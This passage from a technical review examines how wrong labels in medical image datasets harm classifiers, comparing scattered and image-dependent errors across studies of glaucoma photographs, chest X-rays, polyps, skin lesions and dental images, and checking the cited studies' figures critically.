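The differences are much smaller than the theory might suggest. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong, image-dependent noise lowered accuracy by one or two points more than class-dependent noise. With one wrong class and higher noise rates, image-dependent noise was slightly less harmful. The gap is more consistent on CIFAR-100, at three to eight points for noise rates of 20% and 40%. One possible reason for the small differences is that visual similarity is a crude guide to how clearly an image belongs to its class. The errors may also have been too thinly spread to outnumber the correct labels among any large set of similar photographs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

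Results with human labels also suggest that a high noise rate need not be disastrous. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues examined a version of CIFAR-10 in which 40% of the human labels were wrong. They conjectured from model predictions that a wrong answer was the most likely label for at most 4% of the images. A simple classifier built on features from an existing network still reached 95.7% accuracy. However, errors in CIFAR-10 can be spread over nine wrong classes, so a wrong answer is less likely to be the most common label than in a yes-or-no task.

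### Clear cases and borderline cases

Errors on clear cases do more harm because reversing the classifier's decision on them loses more correct decisions. If 95 of 100 patients with nearly identical photographs need referral, a classifier that refers them all is right 95 times. If wrong labels teach it to refer none of them, it is right 5 times. When only 55 need referral, the same reversal lowers the number of correct decisions from 55 to 45.

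However, clear cases also take more errors to reverse. If every error changes "refer" to "do not refer", it takes 46 errors to change the majority label in the clear group and only 6 in the borderline group. Each error then removes up to about two correct decisions in either group. But in the borderline group, errors after the sixth change no more decisions, and many data sets contain few such borderline images.

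Clinicians may make most of their mistakes on borderline images. Oyen and colleagues expect realistic errors to fall on ambiguous cases, such as blurred images, so the pattern they found most harmful is not the one they consider most likely. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) relies on a similar assumption when it uses a network's uncertainty to choose which images to mislabel.

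Menon and colleagues support the objection mathematically. They model graders whose error rate is highest when a patient is equally likely to be positive or negative and falls as the case becomes clearer in either direction. If a + b is below 1 for every image and the difference between a and b meets a further condition, the noisy labels preserve the ranking of patients, so a classifier with enough data could reach the same AUC as with correct labels. If graders usually label doubtful cases "do not refer", the referral threshold still shifts, but the patients affected are those for whom either decision is nearly as good.

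This defence works only if the cases that are hard for the grader are also truly uncertain. An image that confuses one clinician can be clear to another, and a network that has learned from enough correct labels can classify it correctly. For example, some graders in the glaucoma study overlooked a large cup, and artefacts misled some graders in Krause and colleagues' study. Such errors come from inattention, lack of training or a shared misconception, and can occur on images whose correct label is not in doubt. They are dangerous if they affect more than half of the images with a particular appearance.

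### Measuring how unevenly errors fall

A noise rate does not show where the errors are. In June 2026, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, introduced a measure of unevenness called noise transition heterogeneity. It takes four steps:

1. For each image, list the probabilities that it will receive each possible label.
2. Average these lists over all images of the same true class.
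3. For each image, subtract the class average from its own list, square the differences and add them up.
4. Average the results over all images.

The result is zero for evenly spread and class-dependent noise, because all images of a class then have the same list. With two classes, the result is twice the variance of the noise rate within each class, so it is easy to calculate for different distributions of a 15% noise rate.

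| How the 15% of wrong labels are distributed | Noise transition heterogeneity | Accuracy, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 15% wrong everywhere | 0 | 100% |
| 45% wrong in a quarter of images, 5% elsewhere | 0.060 | 100% |
| Just over 50% wrong in about 30% of images, none elsewhere | 0.105 | 70% |
| 60% wrong in a quarter of images, none elsewhere | 0.135 | 75% |
| All wrong in 15% of images, none elsewhere | 0.255 | 85% |

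More uneven noise is therefore not always more harmful. A fixed number of errors does the most harm when wrong labels only just outnumber correct ones on the affected images, because further errors on those images add no harm. The careless grader who labels a random sample scores zero, provided that the probabilities in the first step describe a label from a randomly assigned grader.

Islam and colleagues calculated heterogeneity for CIFAR-10 photographs that they had degraded, for example with blur or low contrast, and then labeled using four networks. Heterogeneity was above zero in all 45 settings but did not always rise with the share of wrong labels. Strong pixelation produced 58.2% wrong labels and a heterogeneity of 0.219, while a moderate glass-like blur produced more wrong labels (64.6%) but lower heterogeneity (0.191).

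Heterogeneity also did not reliably predict the harm to a classifier. Labels from low-contrast photographs had a noise rate of 47.3% and a heterogeneity of 0.140, and a classifier trained on them in the ordinary way, using the undamaged photographs, reached 59.1% accuracy. An older set of artificial errors had almost the same noise rate (47.8%) and a higher heterogeneity (0.152), but accuracy was 63.3%. One likely reason is that low contrast sent many errors to a single class. The share of "cat" labels rose by 19 percentage points, while no class in the older set gained more than 8. Heterogeneity measures how much images differ from the average of their class, so it misses errors that the whole class shares.

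*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) uses a simpler check on data about connected items. It repeats the labelling process ten times and counts how often each item gets a wrong label. If 15% of labels are wrong everywhere, only about 1% of items should be mislabelled in five or more rounds. If the same number of errors is concentrated in one quarter of the items, where 60% of labels are then wrong, the figure is about 21%, because the same items are mislabelled repeatedly.

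Both measures require correct labels, plus either repeated labelling or a model of how errors arise. A data set with one label per image provides none of these, so a project would need several graders to label at least a sample of its images independently. The sample would also need reference labels that do not repeat the graders' shared mistakes.

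## Where the wrong labels gather: diagnosis, finding, grader and patient

When each image has only one label, nobody can directly count the errors on each kind of image. The evidence on where clinicians' errors fall comes from cases where a network's prediction differs from the label, and from smaller studies in which several people read the same images.

### By diagnosis

Hsu and colleagues gave each label a quality score, which is lowest when a network trained without that label predicts a different one with high confidence. When they ranked all 70,000 labels together by this score, most of the "refer" labels were near the bottom.

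| Number of labels | "Refer" among the highest scores | "Refer" among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 37.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 63.9% |
| 25,000 | 8.5% | 44.1% |
| 35,000 | 10.7% | 35.0% |
| 70,000 (all) | 24.6% | 24.6% |

About 37% of all "refer" labels were among the lowest 10,000, compared with 7% of "do not refer" labels.

The published figures are not fully consistent. Combining the two halves of the ranking gives 22.9% "refer" labels overall, not 24.6%. The figure of 37.1% for the lowest 1,000 also conflicts with the 761 "refer" labels among the 1,277 regraded photographs, so the top row of the table does not describe those photographs well.

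The class shares in the table cannot show whether errors are concentrated in one diagnosis. "Refer" labels make up 63.9% of the lowest 10,000, which could mean that graders were wrong most often when they chose to refer, but the networks' weakness on referable eyes would produce the same pattern if every label were correct. On the tune set, the half-data networks misclassified about 56% of the referable photographs and 9.5% of the others. At those rates, with no wrong labels in the training set, they would contradict about 9,600 "refer" labels and 5,000 "do not refer" labels, so "refer" labels would make up 66% of the conflicts, close to the share in the table.

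### A wrong label or a hard case

A low score may mark a hard case rather than a mistake. Suppose 40% of graders would refer patients whose eyes have a certain appearance. A network learns that "do not refer" is the more likely label for such eyes, so every "refer" label on them gets a negative score, even if the patient has glaucoma. Hsu and colleagues give a similar example and add that a 40% chance of referral is still useful for ranking patients.

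The regrading is the only direct test of this explanation. The specialist reversed 88% of the "refer" labels and 72% of the "do not refer" labels, so most labels of both kinds at the extreme end of the ranking were probably wrong.

This result may not hold further up the ranking. The 761 regraded "refer" labels are only about 8% of the 9,600 that the networks would be expected to contradict. Many of the other conflicts have scores near −0.4, meaning the network gave its predicted grade a probability of only 0.4. These are more likely to be hard cases, and nobody regraded them.

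Even at the bottom of the ranking, the regrading shows only that the first label was usually a minority reading. If four in five specialists would choose one answer for a photograph and one in five the other, a second reader would reverse a minority label 80% of the time. Whether the minority is wrong depends on the patient's disease, which a photograph cannot establish. Hsu and colleagues say that without the patient's history, there may be no clear reference label for the photograph on which the regrading specialist agreed with the first grader and another specialist agreed with the network.

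Glaucoma specialists can disagree widely on diagnosis. In *Evaluating Diagnostic Concordance in Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma Among Academic Glaucoma Subspecialists*, pairs of experts gave different diagnoses for 33% to 60% of eyes, and kappa across all three experts was only 0.149. A different specialist would probably have reversed a somewhat different set of the 1,277 labels.

Several independent readers could separate mistakes from hard cases, because they should agree with one another that a mistaken label is wrong but disagree with one another on a hard case. *Automated detection of poor-quality data* describes a test of this kind, in which radiologists read 200 images as pneumonia or normal, including some that a model had flagged as mislabelled. The hypothesis is that the radiologists agree no better than chance on the flagged images, which would mean that those images are hard to read.

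### By finding

The specialist also recorded individual signs of glaucoma in the 1,277 photographs, without seeing the earlier answers.

| Sign | Training photographs with the sign | Answer changed at all | Answer changed between present and absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notch in the rim | 13% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| Bleeding near the disc | 8% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| Damage to the nerve fibre layer | 13% | 34.1% | 32.8% |

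Bleeding is the rarest sign, which may be why its labels seem the most reliable. If 8% of the regraded photographs showed bleeding, a grader who never reported any would be wrong on only 8% of them. A change rate of 9% could therefore mean that graders missed most of the bleeding. The other two signs are equally common in the training set, so rarity does not explain why answers on nerve fibre damage changed 1.7 times as often as answers on notches.

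These rates do not apply to the training set as a whole, because Hsu and colleagues chose the photographs for conflicts over the overall grade. The changes also do not explain many of the reversed referral decisions. The specialist reversed 81% of the decisions, but the three rates in the "changed at all" column add up to 63%, so in at least 18% of the photographs the decision changed and none of these three answers did. Overlooked large cups probably explain some of these reversals. In others, the two graders may have seen the same signs but weighed them differently, since there are no agreed rules for turning the signs into an overall grade.

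Agreement on chest X-ray labels varies by finding. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, used 500 X-rays that eight annotators had each labelled for 14 classes. They repeatedly drew five of the eight at random, took the majority vote as the reference label, and measured how closely the resulting sets of labels agreed. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), the record of these annotations, reports agreement above 90% for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and for support devices such as tubes. Agreement was low for pneumonia and for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

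Any two panels of five drawn from eight people share at least two members, so panels with no members in common would probably agree less. Raw agreement also tends to be high for rare findings, which may explain part of the contrast between findings. The annotators had no clinical history or earlier images, which probably contributes too, because these matter more for diagnosing pneumonia than for spotting a tube. A network that learns all 14 classes from one set of X-rays may therefore get good labels for some and poor labels for others, and an average noise rate would hide the difference.

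### By grader

Hsu and colleagues also put graders in a high-mismatch group if more than 30% of their labels conflicted with the networks' predictions. The last column of the table is inferred from the published percentages, which fit whole numbers only if the table covers 38 of the project's 43 graders and the high-mismatch group has 16 members.

| Role | Share of all graders | Share of the high-mismatch group | Implied number in the high-mismatch group |
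|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma specialist | 34% | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| Retina specialist | 16% | 19% | 3 of 6 |
| Ophthalmologist | 18% | 25% | 4 of 7 |
| Trainee or fellow | 24% | 44% | 7 of 9 |
| Optometrist | 8% | 12% | 2 of 3 |

The contrast between trainees and glaucoma specialists is large, but it does not measure how often either group was wrong. Glaucoma specialists supplied about 44,000 of the 70,000 labels, so the networks mostly learned to grade as they do, a possible bias that Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. A grader with a lower threshold for referral would conflict with the networks more often without necessarily being less accurate.

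The mix of patients each grader sees also matters. The networks missed more than half of the referable eyes, so correct "refer" labels often conflict with their predictions. A grader who labelled every photograph correctly would still exceed the 30% limit if about 45% of those photographs were referable. Hsu and colleagues do not report whether all graders received a similar mix.

Other studies also link agreement between graders to experience. In *Interobserver and Intertest Agreement in Telemedicine Glaucoma Screening with Optic Disk Photos*, 16 ophthalmologists assessed photographs and OCT scans from 1,006 people, with two independent evaluations per person. Kappa was 0.37 overall and 0.61 among experienced evaluators. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the study's kappa values adjusted for how common the disease is imply raw agreement of 79% overall and 91% among experienced evaluators. Training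 can reduce the gap, as *Correlation between Optic Nerve Parameters Obtained Using 3D Nonmydriatic Retinal Camera* reports that residents agreed better with a glaucoma specialist on the stage of optic disc damage after a training programme, and that junior residents improved most.

Leaving out non-specialists' labels, even if they are worse, did not improve the network that Hsu and colleagues trained. Trained on only the 44,000 specialist labels, it had an AUC of 0.941 on the tune set (confidence interval 0.924 to 0.955), compared with 0.954 when trained on all 70,000 labels. The comparison favoured the specialist network, because glaucoma specialists had also labelled the tune set.

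The two networks differ in both the number of photographs and who labelled them, and the study has no network trained on 44,000 labels from a random mix of graders. Better labels may have made up for part of the loss of 26,000 photographs. The result also fits the theory that a careless grader does limited harm when that grader's photographs look like the other graders' photographs.

### By appearance

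Errors concentrated on a visible feature are more dangerous than scattered ones, because a network can learn them. The tilted optic discs of short-sighted eyes are a plausible example. In the glaucoma study, the first grader judged one such disc to be at high risk, but the specialist judged it non-glaucomatous.

Graders cannot ignore a tilted disc, because the eye may also have glaucoma. The review *Myopic tilted disc* cites a study in which the odds of open-angle glaucoma, the most common form, were 3.3 times as high in people with severe short-sightedness. It also reports tilted discs in 39% of short-sighted eyes with glaucoma. A grader can therefore err in either direction, by mistaking the tilt for glaucoma or by attributing signs of glaucoma to the tilt. Hsu and colleagues do not report how many of the low-scoring photographs showed tilted discs, so we cannot tell how concentrated the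 errors were in those photographs.

Tilted discs are also hard for networks, even when the labels are reliable. In *Deep learning-based optic disc classification is affected by optic-disc tilt*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2024) used 2,507 photographs, 40% of which showed tilted discs. Two specialists had confirmed each diagnosis with further tests. The networks sorted the photographs into normal, glaucoma and two other kinds of optic nerve damage.

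| Training photographs | AUC on untilted discs | AUC on tilted discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 0.985 to 0.991 | 0.969 to 0.977 |
| Untilted only | 0.986 to 0.991 | 0.922 to 0.944 |
| Tilted only | 0.950 to 0.957 | 0.924 to 0.935 |

The ranges cover three network designs. All three did worse on tilted discs, whatever they were trained on, so a network's prediction is more likely to differ from a correct label when the disc is tilted. A low quality score is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake on those eyes. Networks trained on both kinds of disc did about four points better on tilted discs than networks trained on tilted discs alone. This suggests that correct labels on ordinary eyes can partly make up for poor labels on unusual ones, although the networks trained on both kinds also had more photographs. The test set had only 203 tilted discs, 32 of them with glaucoma.

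Bowel polyps have a better reference than glaucoma photographs, because a laboratory can examine the tissue. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Typicality- and instance-dependent label noise-combating*, used 152 colonoscopy videos of three types of polyp. An expert's labels disagreed with the laboratory results on 35.5% of the videos, and a beginner's on 50%. When they plotted the videos so that similar ones lay close together, the expert's errors were mostly at the edges of the groups, where the polyps were less typical of their type.

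To test this pattern, Gao and colleagues generated artificial errors that fell mainly on atypical polyps. They then measured the distance between the artificial and human labels. For ordinary labels, this distance is the share of videos on which the two differ.

| Labels compared with the human labels | Distance from the expert | Distance from the beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors on atypical polyps | 0.344 | 0.358 |
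| Evenly spread artificial errors | 0.464 | 0.434 |
| Correct labels, with no errors | 0.355 | 0.500 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that errors on atypical polyps are the most realistic. The last row, which follows from the two error rates, weakens this claim for the expert, whose labels were almost as close to the correct labels as to the artificial ones. The beginner's labels were clearly closer to the artificial ones. In describing their method, they also write that polyps near the boundary between types are the most likely to get a wrong label, but their published formula makes errors more likely further from the boundary.

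The polyp errors fit the view that clinicians mostly mislabel unusual cases, but the glaucoma review found that the most common mistake was overlooking a clear sign.

### By patient group and hospital

Labels are probably worse for some patients than for others. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* gives the examples of a poor scanner in an under-resourced clinic and a less experienced radiologist at a centre that mainly serves one population. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) adds that clinicians may apply different diagnostic criteria to different groups. If they do, the test labels are unreliable too, which makes differences in a classifier's accuracy between groups hard to interpret.

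Few studies have measured where wrong labels gather. The clearest measurement comes from *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), which checked labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Accuracy differed significantly by age and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80. It did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity.

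Part of the age difference could arise even if the program made errors at the same rate for everyone. Suppose that, at every age, it gives the label "No Finding" to 80% of patients without a finding and 20% of patients with one. If half of the younger patients have no finding, 80% of their "No Finding" labels are right. If only a fifth of the older patients have no finding, 50% of their "No Finding" labels are right. The study tested only the program's reading of the text, so a finding that the original radiologist missed on the X-ray would not count as an error.

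*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists were not disproportionately uncertain about any subgroup in a large set of chest X-rays, and infers that label noise is probably not a major cause of the differences in its model's performance between subgroups. That inference is weak because a radiologist can be confident and wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites some evidence of group differences in outlines drawn on images: annotators drew them too tightly or too loosely on certain skin tones and tissue densities, where contrast is lower. An outline that is slightly too wide is a different kind of error from a wrong diagnosis, but low contrast could plausibly cause both.

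If errors do concentrate in certain patient groups, the harm depends on whether a network can recognise the group from the image. According to the mammography study, networks can identify self-reported race almost perfectly from chest X-rays but are much less able to tell a patient's sex from a fundus photograph. A network could therefore learn a separate rule that reproduces errors tied to race in X-rays, while errors tied to sex in fundus photographs would act more like evenly spread noise.

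The evidence that label errors differ between hospitals is also indirect. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compared two programs that extract labels from X-ray reports. For an enlarged heart, their disagreement rate was 39.1% in a widely used public data set and 13.7% in data from the US veterans' health system. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the rates were 10.1% and 0.7%. At least one program must be wrong whenever they disagree, so the same software probably makes more errors on one institution's reports than on another's, likely because the reports are worded differently. *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* lists terminology, local disease prevalence and where a reader trained among the reasons why descriptions of chest X-rays vary. These comparisons do not show whether clinicians at one hospital misread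 images more often than those at another.

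## Measured damage in medical images: spread-out against concentrated errors

Clinicians' errors are hard to locate, but researchers can start from reliable labels, make some wrong on purpose and measure how much accuracy a network loses. The broadest experiment of this kind on medical images is *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, from December 2025. It tests ten methods for handling label noise, several of which recover much of the accuracy lost at 50% noise. The figures below are for ordinary training, which treats every label as correct.

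### Nine kinds of tissue

The main comparison uses small images from bowel cancer slides, each showing one of nine kinds of tissue, such as fat, mucus or smooth muscle. The training set has 89,996 images and the test set has 7,180 correctly labelled ones. The wrong labels are spread evenly in one arm and depend on the image in the other. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

| Wrong labels | Best pass, evenly spread | Best pass, image-dependent | Last five passes, evenly spread | Last five passes, image-dependent |
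|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.3% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 76.6% | 52.3% | 56.5% |
| 90% | 13.4% | 20.8% | 10.2% | 15.1% |

"Best pass" is the pass through the training data after which the network scored highest on the test set. At 20% noise, the two arms differ by about a point, which is no more than the variation between runs. At 50% they differ by 17 points, well above that variation. At 90%, both arms are past their tipping points and the network does little better than guessing, which would be right 11% of the time.

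By the end of training, the gap has disappeared and the image-dependent arm is slightly ahead. Accuracy in both arms is close to the share of correct labels, 80% or 50%. A program that gave each new image the label of the most similar training image would score about the same, because it would copy labels whether they were right or wrong. Memorisation on this scale hides any difference between the two kinds of noise.

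A developer cannot use the test set to choose the best pass, but choosing it with tune labels that contained the same noise worked almost as well at 50% noise, giving 93.0% for evenly spread errors and 76.3% for image-dependent ones. Early stopping therefore prevented nearly all the harm from evenly spread errors, even with noisy tune labels, but it could not undo the harm from image-dependent errors. The benchmark has no run with entirely correct labels, so the table does not show the full loss in either arm.

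### Only the choice of wrong label depends on the image

The benchmark's description says that its image-dependent noise draws on a network's uncertainty, which suggests that hard images get more wrong labels. The published algorithm does something else:

1. Train a helper network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, draw a flip rate at random from a bell curve centred on the intended noise rate, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.
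3. With that probability, replace the correct label.
4. Choose the replacement according to the helper network's probabilities for the eight wrong classes.

The second step does not depend on the image, so a sharp, typical image is as likely to get a wrong label as a blurred one. The experiment therefore tests errors that concentrate on one wrong answer, but not errors that concentrate on hard cases.

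A made-up example shows why this matters at 50% noise but hardly at 20%. Suppose a patch of mucus looks much more like fat than like any other wrong class, so the helper network gives fat 90% of the probability among the wrong classes.

| Wrong labels | Arm | Labelled "mucus" | Most common wrong label | Lead of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Evenly spread | 80% | 2.5% | 77.5 points |
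| 20% | Image-dependent | 80% | 18% | 62 points |
| 50% | Evenly spread | 50% | 6.25% | 43.75 points |
| 50% | Image-dependent | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

A network with many similar images can easily detect a 62-point lead, but a 5-point lead is easy to miss. The measured accuracies fit this explanation well.

The result applies to grading scales but has no direct counterpart in a yes-or-no referral decision, which has only one wrong answer.

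Three other data sets in the benchmark were tested only with image-dependent noise. As noise rose from 20% to 50%, best-pass accuracy fell from 80.6% to 69.6% on skin lesions, from 94.7% to 75.2% on blood cells and from 90.2% to 68.2% on CT images of organs. These losses are similar in size to the 17 points on tissue images, but without a comparison to evenly spread noise, they could be partly due to the higher noise rate itself.

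### Three data sets with real errors

The benchmark also includes three datasets with naturally occurring label errors. DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ contain fundus photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. CheXpert is a large collection of chest X-rays, and the benchmark uses only five of its conditions.

| Data set | Source of training labels | Best pass | Pass chosen on noisy tune labels | Last five passes |
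|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | Community health workers | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Kaggle DR+ | Relabelling with help from over ten ophthalmologists | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| CheXpert | A program that reads radiologists' reports | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

DRTiD is the closest of the three to ordinary single-grader labelling, and its test labels are a good reference because experts agreed on them. Accuracy fell by 15 points between the best pass and the end of training. This looks like memorisation of the health workers' errors, but a network can overfit a training set of only 1,600 photographs even when every label is right. Training on expert labels for the same photographs would have separated the two effects, but the benchmark does not report such a run.

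The other two sets are harder to interpret. According to the benchmark, Kaggle DR+ lacks correct labels even after relabelling. In CheXpert, a finding that the program marked as uncertain is treated as negative in training, whereas one that the radiologists called uncertain but likely is treated as positive in the test set. Some of the network's apparent mistakes come from this change of definition. The low accuracies therefore do not measure how much harm real label errors do.

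### Errors that fall on hard images

Islam and colleagues' benchmark of degraded everyday photographs comes closer to hard-case noise. Each training label comes from one of the four labelling networks, picked at random, so an image that degradation has made hard to read is more likely to get a wrong label.

In Islam and colleagues' data, the errors were concentrated on hard images, at least when the damage was mild. With light artificial frost on the photographs, 10.1% of the labels were wrong. That fell to 2.8% when they left out every photograph that any of the four networks had misread before the damage, so at least 72% of the errors were on photographs that at least one network had already misread. With a severe loss of contrast, the share of wrong labels fell only from 47.3% to 43.7%, because severe damage makes many easy photographs hard. In that case, we can conclude only that at least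 8% of the errors were on photographs a network had already misread.

The older artificial errors in the comparison set came from imperfect networks classifying undamaged photographs. At about 11% noise, ordinary training reached 84.4% accuracy on the older set, 85.0% with labels from frosted photographs and 84.0% with labels from pixelated ones. At 19.4%, it reached 79.1% on the older set and 78.9% with labels from photographs with artificial snow. The gap exceeded one percentage point only near 50% noise, where accuracy was 63.3% on the older set and 60.6% with labels from grainy photographs, which had a slightly higher noise rate.

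In those runs the network trained on the undamaged photographs, whereas in medicine the grader and the network usually work from the same poor image. Training on the damaged photographs had different effects depending on the type of damage, lowering accuracy from 59.1% to 51.4% for low contrast but raising it from 41.2% to 47.8% for a glass-like blur.

Both sets have image-dependent errors, and the experiment shows that the two kinds do similar harm at the rates most likely in clinical data. Neither set has a counterpart with evenly spread errors, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind does more harm than evenly spread errors would. It also uses no medical images.

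In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested hard-case noise on 8,000 colonoscopy images in eight categories. They mislabelled some of the training images, intending the errors to fall on atypical ones, but their published formula contradicts this aim, so it is uncertain where the errors fell. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 87.8% with 15% of the labels wrong, 67.8% with 40% wrong and 34.8% with 70% wrong.

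These accuracies are again only slightly above the shares of correct labels (85%, 60% and 30%), probably for the same reason as with the tissue images. Gao and colleagues chose the version of the network with the highest training accuracy in the last five passes, and a network that memorises more wrong labels has a higher training accuracy. With memorisation this strong, evenly spread errors might have given nearly the same results, but Gao and colleagues did not train a network on such errors.

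They also trained a network on the expert's labels for the polyp videos. It classified 40% of the test videos correctly, compared with 86.7% after training on the laboratory results. The drop is very large, but there were only 15 test videos, so these figures represent 6 and 13 correct answers. A program that always answered "adenoma", the most common of the three types, would get about 8 right on average. The paper is inconsistent about which error rate belongs to the expert and which to the beginner, so either 35.5% or 50% of the expert's labels were wrong.

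### Dermatologists against biopsies

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) had a much larger test and no planted errors. It used 804 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. Each image had one label from a biopsy and another from the majority opinion of the dermatologists who had looked at the image, 21 on average. The majority was wrong on 277 images, or 34.5%.

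The mistakes that remain after a majority vote this large are mostly ones that many graders made, so these labels are a good example of image-dependent errors, although they don't come from a single grader.

Hekler and colleagues trained a network on each set of labels and tested both on 384 of the images, using cross-validation so that no network was tested on images it had trained on.

| Training labels | Accuracy against biopsy | Accuracy against dermatologists' majority |
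|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 73.8% | 64.5% |
| Dermatologists' majority | 64.2% | 75.0% |

The network trained on the dermatologists' labels scored nearly ten points lower than the one trained on biopsy results. This drop alone does not show that shared errors do more harm than scattered ones, because Hekler and colleagues did not also train a network on labels with random errors at the same rate. Scattered errors could also have done great harm in such a small data set, since a network with 35% of its labels wrong at random would need about ten times as many images to do as well as one with correct labels.

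The second column is better evidence that the network learned the dermatologists' mistakes. On the test images, the dermatologists' majority agreed with the biopsy 65.1% of the time, and the network trained on their labels did so 64.2% of the time. If the network's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, it would agree with them on about 54% of the images (0.642 × 0.651 + 0.358 × 0.349), but it agreed on 75%. Some excess agreement is expected, because the same lesions can mislead both dermatologists and networks. The network trained on biopsies also agreed with the dermatologists more often than unrelated mistakes would allow, at 64.5% instead of 57%. But that excess was only 7 points, compared with 21 for the network trained on the dermatologists' labels. The network trained on their labels had therefore learned to repeat their mistakes on lesions it had never seen, which it could not have done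 if the errors had been scattered at random.

The study's limits affect the size of the loss more than they affect this pattern. The network is an older design, the data set is small, and every lesion had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, so easy cases are missing.

### When the test labels contain the same errors

The skin cancer table also shows how a flawed test set can mislead a developer. The network trained on the dermatologists' labels appears better by more than ten points when tested against those labels, but it is worse by almost as much when tested against the biopsies. A developer who had only clinicians' opinions to test against would have chosen the wrong network.

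Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023) studied this effect with dental X-rays in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*. Their network had to draw boxes around calculus, the hardened plaque on teeth. One dentist had drawn the original boxes and a second had checked them. The researchers then resized these boxes in two ways. To create consistent errors, they enlarged or shrank every box by the same factor. To create inconsistent errors, they imitated three annotators who each labelled a third of the images, one drawing accurate boxes, one drawing them too small and one drawing them too large.

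The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1. A detection counts as correct when the predicted box and the reference box share at least half of the area they cover together. With accurate boxes, the network scored 0.77.

| Boxes used in training | Score on accurate test boxes | Score on test boxes with the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| All twice the correct area | 0.24 | No significant loss |
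| A third 20% too small, a third 20% too large | No significant loss | 0.74 |
| A third 30% too small, a third 30% too large | 0.76 | Significant loss |

Consistent errors severely damaged the network, but the damage did not show on the flawed test set. Büttner and colleagues found no significant loss on that test set until the boxes had more than 60 times the correct area. With moderate inconsistent errors, the flawed test set made the network look worse than it was. The too-large and too-small boxes roughly cancelled out in training, but the network still lost points whenever a test box had the wrong size.

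The drop to 0.24 partly reflects the scoring rule. A box with twice the correct area, centred on the right spot, has an overlap of one half with the accurate box. A network that had learned the doubled boxes perfectly would barely pass, and the slightest additional error would make it fail. But a smaller consistent error, shrinking every box by 20%, also lowered the score significantly, while inconsistent errors of 20% did not.

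Drawing boxes is a different task from classification, and a consistent error in size affects all images alike rather than concentrating on one kind of case. The experiment still supports the more general point that a network averages out errors that vary in direction but learns errors that are consistent.

### Random errors in chest X-rays

One older study seems to contradict the finding that networks tolerate scattered errors well. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained a network to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, with between 1% and 32% of the training labels reversed at random. They used three data sets of 15,783 X-rays each. The first came from two Korean hospitals, and a radiologist had checked it against CT scans. The other two were samples from public collections, the US National Institutes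 of Health (NIH) set and CheXpert, whose labels came from programs that read written reports.

| Labels reversed | AUC lost, Korean hospitals | AUC lost, NIH | AUC lost, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2% | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 4% | 0.107 | −0.041 | 0.005 |
| 8% | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 16% | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 32% | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

A negative number means the AUC rose. Jang and colleagues conclude that networks are extremely sensitive to label noise. They think the public collections look robust only because they already contain so many errors that a few more make little difference.

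The losses in the first column are hard to attribute to label noise alone. In theory, evenly spread errors at a rate of 1% raise the number of images needed by about 4%, which should barely change the AUC. The loss is also smaller at 32% than at 16%. Jang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they acknowledge that accuracy did not always seem to level off within 20 passes. Differences between runs could therefore account for much of the column. Their significance tests do not rule this out, because in CheXpert a loss of 0.048 has a p-value of 0.86 while a loss of 0.028 has one below 0.001.

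The results for the public collections were probably flat because the test labels came from the same programs. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random and the classes are about equally common, every difference in AUC shrinks by half. Errors on that scale are plausible, since three physicians who checked samples of 100 X-rays agreed with 61% to 84% of the public labels. The study is more useful as a warning about unchecked test labels and single training runs than as a warning about 1% label noise.

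### Errors in every class but one

Wrong labels in some classes can also affect a class whose own labels are all correct. In *Investigating the impact of class-dependent label noise in medical image classification*, Khanal, Hasan and colleagues (2023) kept one class clean and mislabelled from 0% to 100% of the images in the others, never as the clean class. They ran the experiment on CT images of eleven organs, which look quite different from one another, and on the same nine-class tissue collection as the December 2025 benchmark, at a much lower resolution. They used correctly labelled tuning images to choose the best training pass, and ran each setting at least three times.

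In both collections, accuracy on the mislabelled classes declined slowly until 80% of their labels were wrong, then collapsed. This is close to the theoretical tipping point for errors spread over many classes, which is 90% for the organs and 87.5% for the tissue.

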